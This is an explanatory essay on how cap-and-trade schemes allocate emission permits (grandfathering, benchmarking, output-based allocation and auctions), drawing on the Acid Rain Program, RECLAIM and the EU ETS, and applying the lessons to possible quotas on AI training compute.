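# Allocating permits by historical use: emissions trading and the design of AI compute quotas

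## What does it mean to allocate permits by historical use?

A cap-and-trade scheme limits the total of some activity, issues permits that add up to the limit, and lets the holders trade them. Governments have used such schemes mostly to limit air pollution, especially carbon dioxide (CO2) from power stations and factories. Before trading began, most of the early schemes gave permits free to firms that were already emitting, in proportion to their past emissions. This method is usually called grandfathering, though some official publications call it "grandparenting".

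A government that limited the computing power, or compute, used to train artificial intelligence (AI) would face the same decision. No general cap on training compute is in force. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in September that US President Donald Trump had rejected a slowdown of frontier AI development on the grounds that America must stay ahead of China. A month earlier, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had described its own ideas for domestic limits as tentative. Any account of how to divide compute therefore rests on proposals, existing limits on chip exports, and analogy with emissions, where governments have decades of practice.

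### How a cap creates something to own

Before emissions are capped, the owner of a cement works pays for fuel and limestone but nothing for the CO2 the works emits. After the cap, the owner must hand the government one permit for each tonne. Emissions schemes call this permit an allowance, and it usually covers one tonne of CO2 or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. If the cap is lower than what firms would have emitted without it, allowances are scarce and have a price. The right to emit, which every firm used to have for free, has become an asset that somebody will own.

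Dinan's (2003) paper for the US Congressional Budget Office, *Shifting the Cost Burden of a Carbon Cap-and-Trade Program*, put the possible value of allowances in an American carbon scheme at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. Dinan explained that the government determines who receives this value, while market forces determine who ultimately pays for the allowances, with much of the cost falling on consumers through higher prices. On the estimates Dinan reviewed, less than a fifth of the total value would generally have been enough to cover shareholders' losses in the worst-hit industries. If that is right, a government that gives those industries all the allowances for free gives them much more than is needed to cover those losses.

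Trading lets the cuts happen where they can be made most cheaply, while total emissions stay at the cap. Suppose an allowance for one tonne sells for $100. A firm that can cut a tonne for $30 gains $70 by making the cut and selling the allowance it no longer needs. A firm that would have to spend $150 on the same cut saves $50 by buying the allowance instead.

Grandfathering needs one more ingredient, a baseline: the past period or quantity from which the regulator calculates each firm's share. Tokyo's scheme, for example, uses three consecutive years from between 2002 and 2007. The choice of years is contentious, since a firm that has shrunk since then gets more than it now needs and a firm that has grown gets less. It also has to come early. The World Bank and ICAP's *Emissions Trading in Practice* (2021), a handbook for governments, contains a warning that firms may otherwise push up their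 emissions to earn a larger allocation. (ICAP is the International Carbon Action Partnership, a forum for governments on emissions trading.)

### Four ways to share out 90 permits

A hypothetical industry has two firms. In the baseline year, Firm A emitted 60 tonnes and Firm B emitted 40. Each made 50 units of the same product, so A emitted 1.2 tonnes per unit and B emitted 0.8. A newcomer, Firm C, is about to open a plant and has no past emissions. The government caps emissions at 90 tonnes a year, and permits trade at $100 a tonne, so a year's permits are worth $9,000. For simplicity, the price stays at $100, although in practice the allocation method can change it.

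Under **grandfathering**, the regulator multiplies each firm's past emissions by an adjustment factor, here 90/100, or 0.9, so that the total matches the cap. A receives 54 permits worth $5,400, B receives 36 worth $3,600, and C receives none.

The method is attractive because it is simple, since the regulator needs only a record of emissions. Free permits also help compensate owners whose plant loses value under the cap. But A gets 50% more permits than B for making the same quantity of goods. The International Energy Agency (IEA) notes that many regard the method as a reward for the status quo, and that it can penalise firms that cut their emissions early. Suppose B had also emitted 60 tonnes until it replaced an old furnace shortly before the baseline year. If B had waited until after the baseline year, the two firms would have had equal baselines and received 45 permits each. By acting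 early, B loses nine permits a year, worth $900.

Under **benchmarking**, the regulator multiplies each firm's past output by a standard rate of emissions per unit, regardless of what the firm actually emitted. A and B each made 50 units, so at a rate of 0.9 tonnes per unit each receives 45 permits, worth $4,500, and the cap is used up exactly. B no longer gets fewer permits for being clean. C still receives nothing because it has no past output.

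Regulators often choose a stricter rate. The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), which grandfathered most permits in its first two phases, now bases its benchmarks on the average of the most efficient 10% of plants in each sector, according to the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*. If the regulator in the example used B's rate of 0.8, A and B would get 40 permits each and ten would be left over. The government could sell those or keep them in a new entrant reserve, a stock of permits for new or expanding plants.

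**Output-based allocation** is benchmarking that uses current output instead of past output. Suppose C opens its plant and makes 25 units a year, while A and B still make 50 each. At a rate of 0.9 permits per unit, A and B can each claim 45 permits and C can claim 22.5. These claims total 112.5, which exceeds the cap of 90, so the regulator multiplies each one by 0.8. A and B then receive 36 permits each ($3,600) and C receives 18 ($1,800). The World Bank and ICAP judge this the only method of free allocation that deals adequately with newcomers.

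However, this method subsidizes output. After scaling, each unit produced earns its maker 0.72 of a permit, worth $72. If the scaling factor stays the same, A needs $120 of permits to make an extra unit but pays only $48 after counting the permits it earns. C, whose modern plant emits 0.6 tonnes per unit, needs only $60 of permits, so it gains $12 in permits for every extra unit. Product prices then rise less than they would under a fixed allocation, which gives customers less reason to use the product sparingly.

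Output-based allocation is one form of updating, which means recalculating free permits from recent behaviour. A regulator can also update from recent emissions, which does more to weaken the incentive to cut them. If A's emissions this year set its allocation next year at the same factor of 0.9, each tonne A cuts today saves it $100 now but loses it $90 worth of permits a year later, a net gain of only about $10.

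Under **auctioning**, the government sells all 90 permits and takes in $9,000. C buys on the same terms as A and B. Owners of old plants get no compensation unless the government pays it out of the proceeds.

| Method | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C (newcomer) | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering | 54 permits, $5,400 | 36 permits, $3,600 | none | nothing |
| Benchmarking at 0.9 | 45 permits, $4,500 | 45 permits, $4,500 | none | nothing |
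| Output-based, scaled to the cap | 36 permits, $3,600 | 36 permits, $3,600 | 18 permits, $1,800 | nothing |
| Auctioning | none free | none free | none free | $9,000 |

Schemes often mix these methods, selling permits to one sector and giving them free to another. ICAP notes that almost every scheme now operating uses some form of free allocation.

### What it costs to use a free permit

A firm that received a permit for free still bears a cost when it uses the permit, because it gives up the chance to sell it. When A emits a tonne and surrenders a permit, it forgoes the $100 that another firm would have paid, which economists call an opportunity cost. C, which has to buy its permits, pays the same $100 in cash. Both firms therefore gain $100 by emitting one tonne less. ICAP's *Allocation* (2023) makes the general point that free permits keep the incentive to cut emissions, though its strength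 depends on the allocation method. A fixed allocation preserves the full incentive, while updating can weaken it.

The allocation always changes who is richer. C emits 15 tonnes a year and pays $1,500 for permits under either grandfathering or an auction. Its rivals, A and B, must also pay for every tonne under an auction, but under grandfathering they start the year with free permits worth $9,000 between them. Many economists have argued that the allocation affects only wealth, so the final pattern of emissions after trading does not depend on who received the permits first. This claim, known as the independence property, holds only under certain conditions.

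Opportunity cost also gives A a reason to charge its customers more, because using a permit costs A $100 whether or not A paid for it. The share of the permit cost that a firm adds to its prices is called the cost pass-through. A firm that charges customers for permits it got free may earn a windfall profit, which is profit above what it would have made without the scheme, gained through no effort of its own.

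Some firms can't raise their prices without losing customers. A steelmaker, for example, may lose them to imports from a country without a carbon price. Production and its emissions may then move to places with weaker rules, which is called carbon leakage. The local economy shrinks, and global emissions fall little or not at all. Governments cite this risk more than any other when they continue to give permits away.

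### Compute: chips owned and chips used

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform in training an AI model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and Our World in Data equates one FLOP with a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. (FLOP per second is something else: the speed of a chip.) The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a database of models, explains in Epoch AI's *Estimation* how to work out the total from hardware:

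training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips reach in practice, typically 30 to 50% in large training runs. Training the image model ImageGPT took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single Nvidia V100 chip. At a peak of 125 trillion operations per second and 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* gives a figure of about 10²⁷ FLOP for today's leading models, more than 100,000 times as much.

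The threshold in that headline is a proposed cutoff for safety rules, and any number of companies could cross it if they complied with those rules. It doesn't limit the total amount of computing power, so there would be no permits to allocate. If a government instead capped the total below what companies wanted to use, each company or state would need a compute quota, a limited right to own or use a certain amount of AI computing power, and that right would have value from the first day. Such a cap looks more feasible to enforce than limits on other ingredients of AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that regulators can detect large clusters of chips, count them and deny them to particular users, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

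A government could cap the stock of chips that each company holds, or it could cap what companies do with them. By the formula above, a company with a fixed stock doubles its training compute by running the chips for 200 days instead of 100, and gains another two-thirds if it raises utilisation from 30% to 50%. A cap on chips is in this respect like a limit on the number of power stations, with no limit on how hard their owners run them. It also covers chips that serve customers and never train anything. A cap on use is closer to an emissions cap, because the holder uses up its permits as it runs the chips, but someone has to track what the chips are doing. One such proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), would have companies log every workload in GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and cut the share that goes to making models more capable.

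Counting the stock is difficult because chips differ. The common solution is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a mixed collection as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total computing power. Epoch AI converts chips by their maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic, but cautions that different chips have different strengths and weaknesses. A regulator who used a different measure would rank the holders differently.

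If permits are allocated by past behavior, the choice between counting chip stock and counting chip use also determines who receives them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* shows that the vast majority of the compute OpenAI and Anthropic use belongs to other companies. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63% in early 2024. A baseline of past ownership would give the permits for the chips that trained OpenAI's models to the companies that own those chips, while a baseline of past use would give them to OpenAI, which could take them to any other provider with spare chips.

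## How did the first schemes hand out permits, and why free?

The first large emissions trading schemes gave away nearly all their permits, but they differed in what they counted as past use. RECLAIM, which covers the Los Angeles area, began in 1994, the US Acid Rain Program in 1995 and the EU ETS in 2005. Officials in each scheme had to choose a baseline from records that were incomplete or favoured some firms, and the firms knew how much money depended on the choice.

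### The Acid Rain Program

Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990 to cut sulfur dioxide (SO2) from power stations. One allowance covers one US ton (2,000 pounds) of SO2. Joskow and Schmalensee (1998), in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, put the expected value of the allowances at about $5 billion a year. Schmalensee had helped prepare the government's proposal and negotiate it with the Senate.

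From 1995 to 1999 the program covered only the 261 dirtiest generating units. The basic formula for each was:

yearly allowances = average yearly fuel use in 1985–87 × 2.5 pounds of SO2 per million Btu

A Btu, or British thermal unit, measures the heat in the fuel. In 2000 the program expanded to cover almost every fossil-fuel power station in the country, under a cap of roughly 9 million tons a year. The rate in the formula fell to 1.2 pounds, or to the generating unit's 1985 rate if that was lower.

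A unit that burned 20 trillion Btu of fuel a year at 4 pounds of emissions per million Btu emitted 40,000 tons a year. The formula gives it 25,000 allowances a year in the first phase and 12,000 in the second. A cleaner unit that burned as much fuel but emitted 0.8 pounds per million Btu gets 8,000 a year in the second phase, equal to its past emissions. The rule is therefore a kind of benchmarking for dirty units and grandfathering for clean ones. Because it counts fuel burned instead of electricity produced, an inefficient unit gets more than an efficient one that produces the same amount of electricity.

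The figure of 1.2 pounds had been the legal limit for new coal plants since 1971. In *The Allocation of European Union Allowances*, Buchner, Carraro and Ellerman (2006) think this long-standing legal status made a common rate acceptable to such a varied group of power stations.

Congress then added to the formula. About 30 provisions governed the second phase, some so narrow that they fitted a single state or company. One applied to states with more than 30 million kilowatts of generating capacity and population growth of over 25% between 1980 and 1988, a description that fitted only Florida. Another helped two small units in Springfield, Missouri, by requiring that the local system have fewer than 78,000 customers. Senator Quentin Burdick, who chaired the Senate's environment committee, secured extra allowances for five units in North Dakota, the state he represented. One clause of the U.S.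 Code even let owners of certain units choose their baseline. They could replace a unit's recorded fuel use with the amount it would have burned at 60% of capacity, which was attractive if the unit had stood idle for much of 1985–87.

These favors did little to loosen the cap, because a clause known as the ratchet scaled nearly all allocations down to a fixed total. Any extra allowances one company got from a special provision therefore came at the expense of the others. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worked out the figures in 1992, the ratchet removed about 9.6% of the allowances due under the other provisions. Most of the people involved had expected less than 5%.

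The EPA also withheld 2.8% of each unit's allowances and auctioned them every year. Independent power producers and fast-growing utilities had worried that established companies would refuse to sell their allowances at any price, and the auction gave them a place to buy. The EPA returned the proceeds to the units from which it had withheld the allowances, so the auction raised no public money.

### RECLAIM and the best year

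The South Coast Air Quality Management District (South Coast AQMD), which regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles, adopted RECLAIM in 1993. The program capped emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx) from more than 350 facilities and sulfur oxides from about 40. South Coast AQMD's *Allocations for Oxides of Nitrogen (NOx) and Oxides of Sulfur (SOx)* (1993) sets out the allocation rule. For each piece of equipment, the regulator took the amount of fuel or material it used or processed in the facility's busiest year between 1989 and 1992, and multiplied this by a standard emission factor for that type of equipment. The permit holder could name the year. If the result was below the facility's reported 1992 emissions, and the facility had been obeying the existing rules, the regulator raised its starting allocation to the 1992 figure.

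Letting every firm base its permits on its highest year inflates the total. Suppose one plant burned 100, 90, 80 and 60 units of fuel in the four years, while another burned 60, 70, 80 and 100. Together they burned 160 units every year. But the first plant picks 1989 and the second picks 1992, so they receive permits for 200 units, 25% more than they burned together in any year. The rule also let facilities claim adjustments. The California Air Resources Board, the state regulator, regarded the resulting increases as an anticipated effect of the rule.

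South Coast AQMD did plan to shrink the allocations. It calculated a second, lower allocation for 2000 from stricter emission factors, reduced each facility's permits in equal yearly steps to reach it, and made a further cut by 2003. Still, the early cap did not bind. Total NOx emissions stayed below total allocations from 1994 to 1999, according to EPA's *An Evaluation of the South Coast Air Quality Management District's Regional Clean Air Incentives Market* (2002). The regulator had used models to predict that a permit for one ton would cost $11,257 by 1999, but permits for 1999 sold that year for an average of $1,827.

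The surplus of permits ran out just as demand for electricity jumped. Permits for 2000 sold for an average of $4,284 a ton in 1999 and more than $45,000 a ton in 2000. South Coast AQMD blamed the extra power generation, the falling supply of permits, and delays by power companies and others in installing pollution controls. It had warned that emissions would soon reach the cap, but most firms had not acted. The generous baseline was therefore only part of the problem, though years of cheap permits had given firms little reason to install controls sooner. In 2001 the regulator removed power producers from the trading program.

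A plan to extend RECLAIM to vapors from paints, inks and solvents shows how far a baseline can be from current emissions. The plan let about 1,400 firms choose 1989 or 1990 as their baseline year. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Discovery of Major Flaw Forces Smog Plan Overhaul* (1995), this resulted in permits for 52 tons a day in 1996, although the same firms had emitted only 28 tons a day in 1993. Emissions had fallen mainly because of a recession, which hit the local aerospace industry hard. Officials had deliberately allowed some excess so that firms would not be held to their recession output, but they had not noticed that total emissions could stay above current levels until 2005.

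### National plans in the EU

When the EU's scheme opened, it left most of the allocation to the 25 member states. The 2003 directive that created the scheme required each government to give away at least 95% of its allowances in phase 1 (2005–07) and at least 90% in phase 2 (2008–12). Each government drew up a national allocation plan, usually by fixing a national total, dividing it among industries, and then splitting each industry's share among plants, mostly in proportion to their recent emissions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reviewed each plan and could reject it.

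Hardly any government knew how much CO2 individual plants had emitted. National figures came from statistics on total energy use, which didn't show the emissions of a particular brickworks or paper mill. When officials did have figures for a plant, they could differ by up to 20% from what the firm submitted. The plans were due by March 2004, and many governments had no legal power to demand the data, so they asked firms to volunteer it. Buchner and colleagues were surprised at how well firms cooperated, but a firm that sent no figures could expect to get no allowances.

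Missing records also limited which years governments could use as a baseline. Germany wanted to use 1990, which would have rewarded plants that cut their emissions early, but no reliable plant-level figures existed for that year. Most governments instead used the last few years, then made the result less harsh for firms. Britain let firms exclude their lowest-emission year, and Hungary negotiated a baseline with each large emitter.

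Governments used forecasts to set their national totals because they did not want them to differ much from what their industries were expected to emit anyway. Most gave manufacturers roughly what they were forecast to need and left power stations with the shortage. For example, a government might have 100 million allowances, factories that expect to emit 42 million tonnes and power stations that expect to emit 63 million. The factories would receive 42 million allowances and the power stations 58 million, about 8% less than they need.

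Using forecasts also let every industry argue about its expected growth. In Britain, the number of sectors rose from 14 to 52 as groups of firms explained why their own growth would be different. The Commission cut several totals that looked too generous, but international targets had little influence on the plans. Denmark, for example, had agreed to a national target about 26% below recent emissions, yet gave the firms in the scheme about 3% more allowances than their baseline emissions.

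When a cap is set so close to forecast emissions, a small error in the forecast can remove the scarcity. For example, a government that expects emissions of 100 and issues 99 allowances is planning for a shortage of one, but if emissions turn out to be 96, there is a surplus of three.

### April 2006

Phase 1 of the EU's emissions trading scheme had been running for more than a year before anyone could compare the allowances with measured emissions. In April 2006, governments began to publish the verified figures for 2005, which showed that emissions across the scheme had been a few percent below the number of allowances. The price, which had been about €30 a tonne, roughly halved within days. Holders could not carry phase 1 allowances over into phase 2, so a surplus at the end of 2007 would be worthless, and by late that year an allowance cost only a few cents.

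The surplus was uneven across countries. Buchner and colleagues report that plants in 2005 were short of allowances by 18% in Britain, 16% in Ireland and 6% in Spain, so other countries must have had large excesses. Some firms had spare allowances because they had cut their emissions in response to the price, so not all of the surplus came from bad forecasts. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group that supports emissions trading, accepts that governments issued too many allowances in phase 1 but points out that firms still invested in reductions.

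Phase 2 kept the national plans and the free allowances. The Commission could now check the plans against measured emissions, and it cut most of the totals governments proposed. However, the Congressional Research Service, in *Climate Change and the EU Emissions Trading Scheme (ETS)*, found that phase 2 began with unresolved problems over allocation and reserves for new plants. The recession that started in 2008 then pushed emissions down, and a surplus built up again.

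### The reasons for free permits

In the United States, permits were free partly out of habit. Older pollution rules limited how much a power station could emit but did not charge it for the pollution that remained. *Allocation in Air Emissions Markets* (Ellerman, 2009) explains that free permits kept this arrangement, and that few people outside the negotiations noticed the permits were worth billions. Most recipients were also electric utilities whose prices regulators set according to cost. In theory, a utility that got its permits free would charge its customers less, so the benefit seemed to go to households.

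Another reason for giving permits away free was to compensate firms for "stranded" investment, meaning plants that lose their value under the cap. Buchner and colleagues connect this to the norm that people who have long used a resource have a strong claim to go on using it, which political scientists have found in the division of grazing land and fisheries.

The allocations matched the losses poorly, though. In the second phase of the Acid Rain Program, the dirtiest class of units received allowances for only 36% of their baseline emissions, while units already below 1.2 pounds received 28% more than they had emitted. In Europe, *Allocation of Carbon Emission Certificates in the Power Sector* calculated that free allowances would make both a typical coal-fired power station and a modern gas-fired one more valuable than before the scheme, so their owners would have no loss to recover.

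Governments in Europe also wanted an allocation method simple enough to finish on time. Benchmarks require officials to sort plants by product and agree on a rate for each, and the Netherlands developed 120 benchmarks before giving up. This is a good reason to prefer past emissions to benchmarks, but not to auctions, which need no baseline.

Fear of foreign competition mattered in Europe too, and led governments to give manufacturers roughly as many allowances as they were expected to need. It doesn't explain why power stations, which faced no rivals from outside the EU, also received most of their allowances free, or why Congress gave free allowances to American utilities.

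### Would the schemes have passed without them?

Supporters of free allocation often say that no scheme would have passed without it. For the Acid Rain Program, Congress's failure to pass an acid rain bill throughout the 1980s is weak evidence of this, because the failed bills proposed conventional regulation, some with a national electricity tax to share the cost, and none included an auction of permits. New leadership may also help explain why the program passed in 1990. George H. W. Bush, who had promised to be an environmental president, had replaced Ronald Reagan, and a senator who wanted acid rain controls had replaced one from coal-producing West Virginia as majority leader.

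Most of the coal states that had blocked earlier bills did badly in the allocation, which suggests that free allowances were not mainly a way to buy off opponents. Joskow and Schmalensee found that in the final second-phase allocation, West Virginia received 18% less and Pennsylvania 14% less than the average of three plausible alternatives. Coal states may have cared more about other things, such as help for miners and the extra first-phase allowances for power stations that fitted scrubbers, which remove sulfur from the smoke and so let a plant keep burning high-sulfur coal.

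Congress never held a recorded vote on the allocation, so Joskow and Schmalensee simulated votes, assuming that members would back whichever rule gave their state more allowances. Pure grandfathering, an equal percentage cut in everyone's past emissions, lost the simulated Senate vote 70 to 24 to a rule based on the 1.2-pound rate, because too many states were already fairly clean and would have done badly under it. The final allocation did much better, and it beat most of the alternatives when members were assumed to ignore small differences. All the rules they tested gave the permits away, so the simulation shows which free allocation could pass but not whether an auction could have.

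In Los Angeles, the evidence for the claim comes mostly from industry's own statements. When officials considered tightening the 1995 plan for paints and solvents, a lawyer for aerospace firms warned that support for it "would disappear" if officials held firms to recession-level emissions. He was bargaining for his clients, so his warning is weak evidence of what they would have accepted.

EU governments disliked auctions. The directive let them sell up to 5% of their phase 1 allowances, but only four planned to sell any, for a combined 0.13% of the total. Hungary's finance minister wanted to sell the full 5% but got 2.5% after existing firms objected. But Danish power companies favored auctions throughout the EU because they expected fewer free allowances than their foreign competitors. The collapse of the Commission's earlier plan for a carbon tax does not prove that firms had to get their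 permits free, because EU taxes needed the consent of every member state and emissions trading did not.

The best argument for the claim is that an auction could have left companies worse off than conventional rules, giving them good reason to prefer those rules to trading. Ellerman points out that American regulators could always fall back on conventional rules, under which companies pay to clean up but pay nothing for the emissions they are still allowed. Free permits left companies at least as well off as under those rules, and also let them trade. Free permits therefore probably did help win industry over to trading, but this doesn't show that no cap could have passed without them. In 2009 a group of northeastern US states began to cap CO2 from power stations under the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, and they sold most of the permits from the start.

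## Does it matter for efficiency who gets the permits first?

Many economists regarded free permits as a cheap way to win industry's support. If the independence property holds, emissions after trading don't depend on who gets the permits first, so a legislature can give them to groups that might block the bill and still meet the cap at the lowest cost.

### Two firms facing one price

Firms A and B from the earlier example emit 60 and 40 tonnes without a cap, and we can leave out the newcomer, C, here. Under a cap of 90 tonnes, A and B must cut ten tonnes between them. Suppose A's marginal cost, the cost of cutting one more tonne, rises by $12.50 with every tonne it cuts, and B's rises by $50.

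At a permit price of $100, A cuts eight tonnes and B cuts two, because any further cut would cost either firm more than $100 a tonne. Together they make the ten tonnes of cuts the cap requires, so $100 is the price at which demand for permits matches the cap. A spends $400 on its cuts and B spends $100. If the firms could not trade and had grandfathered shares of 54 and 36 permits, A would have to cut six tonnes and B four, at a combined cost of $625 instead of $500.

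Each firm can decide how much to cut without knowing how many free permits it has. Firm A emits 52 tonnes whether it gets 54 permits and sells two or gets 45 and buys seven.

| Who gets the 90 permits | A emits | B emits | A's gain or loss | B's gain or loss | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering: 54 to A, 36 to B | 52 | 38 | −$200 | −$300 | 0 |
| Equal shares: 45 each | 52 | 38 | −$1,100 | +$600 | 0 |
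| All 90 to A | 52 | 38 | +$3,400 | −$3,900 | 0 |
| Auction | 52 | 38 | −$5,600 | −$3,900 | +$9,000 |

The gains and losses in every row add up to a loss of $500, the cost of the cuts.

The algebra is short. Fowlie and Perloff (2008), in *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs*, write a firm's profit in essentially this form:

profit = R(e) + p × (F − e) = R(e) − p × e + p × F

Here e is the firm's emissions, R(e) is what it earns before counting permits, p is the permit price and F is the number of free permits. The last term, p × F, is a lump sum. It makes the owners richer but does not depend on e, so it does not affect which level of emissions is most profitable. The firm emits up to the point where one more tonne adds exactly p to its earnings. This gives one equation for each of the two firms, and the cap adds a third by requiring their emissions to sum to 90. These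 three equations determine A's emissions, B's emissions and the price, and none of them contains F.

The idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that if the law assigns a right clearly and people can bargain over it at no cost, the right will be used in the same way whoever holds it first. Under those conditions, a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops will keep the same number of cattle whether the law makes the rancher pay for the damage or leaves the neighbour to pay the rancher to keep fewer. In 1968 John Dales proposed a market in rights to pollute, and in 1972 David Montgomery worked out the mathematics of such a market. Montgomery's proof assumes that no trader is large enough to affect the price and that trading costs nothing.

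### Large traders

Robert Hahn dropped the first of those assumptions in 1984. In his model, one dominant firm knows that its trades move the permit price, and the other firms are too small to affect it. If the dominant firm is a seller, it sells too few permits in order to keep the price high, and uses the extra ones itself instead of making cheap emissions cuts. If it is a buyer, it buys too few in order to keep the price low, and makes expensive cuts instead. The firm has a reason to distort the price unless its allocation equals the number of permits it would use in a competitive market.

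The example shows how large the effect might be if A is the dominant firm and B stands for many small firms with the same combined costs. If A receives exactly 52 permits, the price stays at $100. With its grandfathered 54, A does best by selling about 1.1 permits instead of two, which raises the price to about $144 and the cost of meeting the cap from $500 to about $525. With 50 permits, A buys 1.1 instead of two, the price falls to about $56, and the total cost is again about $525. A's trades are small here compared with its emissions, and the distortion grows as its allocation moves further from 52.

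A regulator can't easily avoid this by choosing the right allocation, because it would have to know the dominant firm's costs. An auction doesn't necessarily help either, since a large buyer can hold down its bids.

### The cost of trading

A firm that wants to trade has to learn how the market works, find a partner and usually pay a broker. Robert Stavins showed in 1995 that these transaction costs can make emissions depend on who gets the permits first. If the transaction cost rises with each extra permit, a firm that starts with fewer permits will buy enough to cover only part of its shortfall and cut its emissions to cover the rest. Juan-Pablo Montero later showed that adding uncertainty about whether a regulator will approve a trade has a similar effect, even when the transaction cost per permit is constant.

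RECLAIM, the Los Angeles scheme, started with no official marketplace. According to Fowlie and Perloff, brokers initially charged $150 per trade plus 3.5% of its value, or 18.5% of a $1,000 trade but less than 4% of a $100,000 trade, so small firms had more reason to stay out of the market. Private firms soon set up an electronic auction and brokerage services, and by 2003 only 12% of facilities had never traded. Still, earlier studies of RECLAIM and of a scheme in Chile had found signs that firms complied largely by using their own permits.

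In 2008 a U.S. federal appeals court ruled against the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which would have created the largest emissions trading program in the country. The court questioned whether the initial allocation of permits was irrelevant, and thought it "hardly likely" that trading costs would be small.

Managers may also treat permits they already hold differently from permits they must buy, even when trading is cheap. A manager with spare permits may see no need to cut emissions, even though any unused permit could be sold. Research on Belgian manufacturers in the EU ETS found that they invested more in cutting emissions when their allocation fell short of their emissions than when it exceeded them.

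### When a free permit is more than a lump sum

The derivation works only if F is fixed. Under updating, F depends on what the firm does, so the last term in the profit equation no longer drops out.

In the earlier case, A's free permits are 0.9 times its emissions the year before, so A keeps only a tenth of the permit price for each tonne it cuts. If the government auctions the rest of the 90 permits and B buys what it needs, A cuts less and the price rises to about $357, high enough for B to make up the difference. A cuts 2.9 tonnes and B cuts 7.1, so meeting the cap costs about $1,330 instead of $500. Much of the extra cost comes from treating the two firms differently. If the same rule applied to both, the price would rise even further, but A would again cut eight tonnes and B two, because both would face the same weakened incentive. Rules that take permits away from plants that close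 also break the assumption that F is fixed.

Price regulation can have a similar effect. A regulator that bases a utility's prices on its costs may require the utility to pass any money from selling permits on to its customers. The utility then has little reason to sell, and may use a permit that another firm would have paid $100 for. If the regulator also counts free permits as costing nothing, customers pay too little for electricity and use more of it.

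Credit limits matter because the derivation assumes that a firm can always raise the money for a profitable purchase. Under an auction, A needs $5,200 a year for permits. If its bank won't lend any more, A might have to postpone a new furnace that would have paid for itself. With free permits, A could have financed the furnace by selling them or with the money it saved by not having to buy them. The lump sum does affect emissions in that case, but the direction isn't obvious, because the same money might let a struggling plant with high emissions stay open.

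Grandfathering can also do harm before any trading starts. In Costello and Grainger's model, firms overproduce to raise their baselines when they expect a future market to allocate permits in proportion to past output. The result can be worse for both welfare and the environment than no regulation. The independence property does not rule this out, because it takes the firms' histories as given.

### The money an auction would raise

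Even if A emits 52 tonnes and B 38 under every allocation, an auction raises $9,000 for the government, while giving the permits away raises nothing. The government could use that money to cut taxes on wages and profits, which discourage some worthwhile work and investment. Economists call this revenue recycling. If each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 25 cents through this lost activity, cutting taxes by $9,000 would save $2,250, more than four times what the firms spend on cutting emissions.

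A cap on emissions raises the price of electricity and other goods even if the permits are free. Higher prices reduce what a wage can buy, which discourages work much as a tax would. If the government auctions the permits instead of giving them away, it can use the revenue to offset this effect.

The gain depends on how the government uses the auction revenue. If it sends every household an equal payment, the auction may be fairer than free allocation but does not reduce the harm from taxes. If it spends the revenue on projects worth less than they cost, the auction could leave the country worse off. This is consistent with the independence property, which covers where emissions happen but not the effects of taxes elsewhere in the economy.

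### Random assignment in Los Angeles

It is hard to test whether a firm's initial permit allocation affects its emissions, because grandfathering gives the most permits to the firms that emit the most. Allocations and emissions would be correlated even if permits had no influence on emissions. Fowlie and Perloff (2004), in *The Effect of Pollution Permit Allocations on Firm-Level Emissions*, initially reported that allocations in RECLAIM did help determine emissions, especially among firms with high trading costs. Four years later, using a better method, they no longer found the effect.

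The method relied on the regulator's random assignment of firms to two groups, which was meant to prevent them from all trying to adjust their permit holdings at the end of the year. One group's permit year ran from January to December, and the other's from July to June. Every facility's allocation was cut at the start of its permit year, so from January to June facilities in the July group still had the previous year's higher allocation, about 13% more permits than comparable facilities in the January group. If extra permits cause extra emissions, the July group should have emitted more in those months.

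Fowlie and Perloff had quarterly data on about 360 facilities from 1994 to 2003. Within each facility over time, 10% more permits went with 4 to 5% more emissions. When they used only the differences that came from the random assignment, both main estimates were slightly negative and neither was statistically different from zero. At the 95% confidence level, the more precise estimate rules out a rise in emissions of more than about 1.3% for 10% more permits, while the other is consistent with a rise of up to about 6%. The 2013 journal version reached the same conclusion, and J-PAL's *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs in the United States* describes the findings as support for the theory but not proof.

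The correlation in the simple comparison probably arose because the regulator gave more permits in later years to facilities where it expected cuts to be difficult. Those facilities would have emitted more anyway. From 2001 to 2003, when all allocations fell at the same rate, the correlation vanished even in the simple comparison, though the estimate for those years is very imprecise.

RECLAIM was a hard test of the property, since its trading costs and uncertain rules should have made the property more likely to fail. But the random assignment changed only when permits arrived within the year. A facility got the same number over the whole program in either group, so its owners were no richer and had no more money to invest. Firms could also buy and use permits from either group, and extra permits were worth little in the early years, when the cap did not bind. The experiment is good evidence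 that managers did not run their plants harder just because they held more permits that quarter, but it can't show how they would have responded to a permanently larger allocation.

### European power companies

In the first phase of the EU ETS, Spain used a nonlinear formula to allocate free permits to coal plants, so allocations varied in ways that the plants' ordinary running costs did not explain. Reguant and Ellerman (2008), in *Grandfathering and the endowment effect*, used this variation to test whether free permits influenced how companies ran their plants, and found no systematic relationship between a generating unit's allocation and its production. Like the RECLAIM test, this study concerns the operation of existing plants over a short period.

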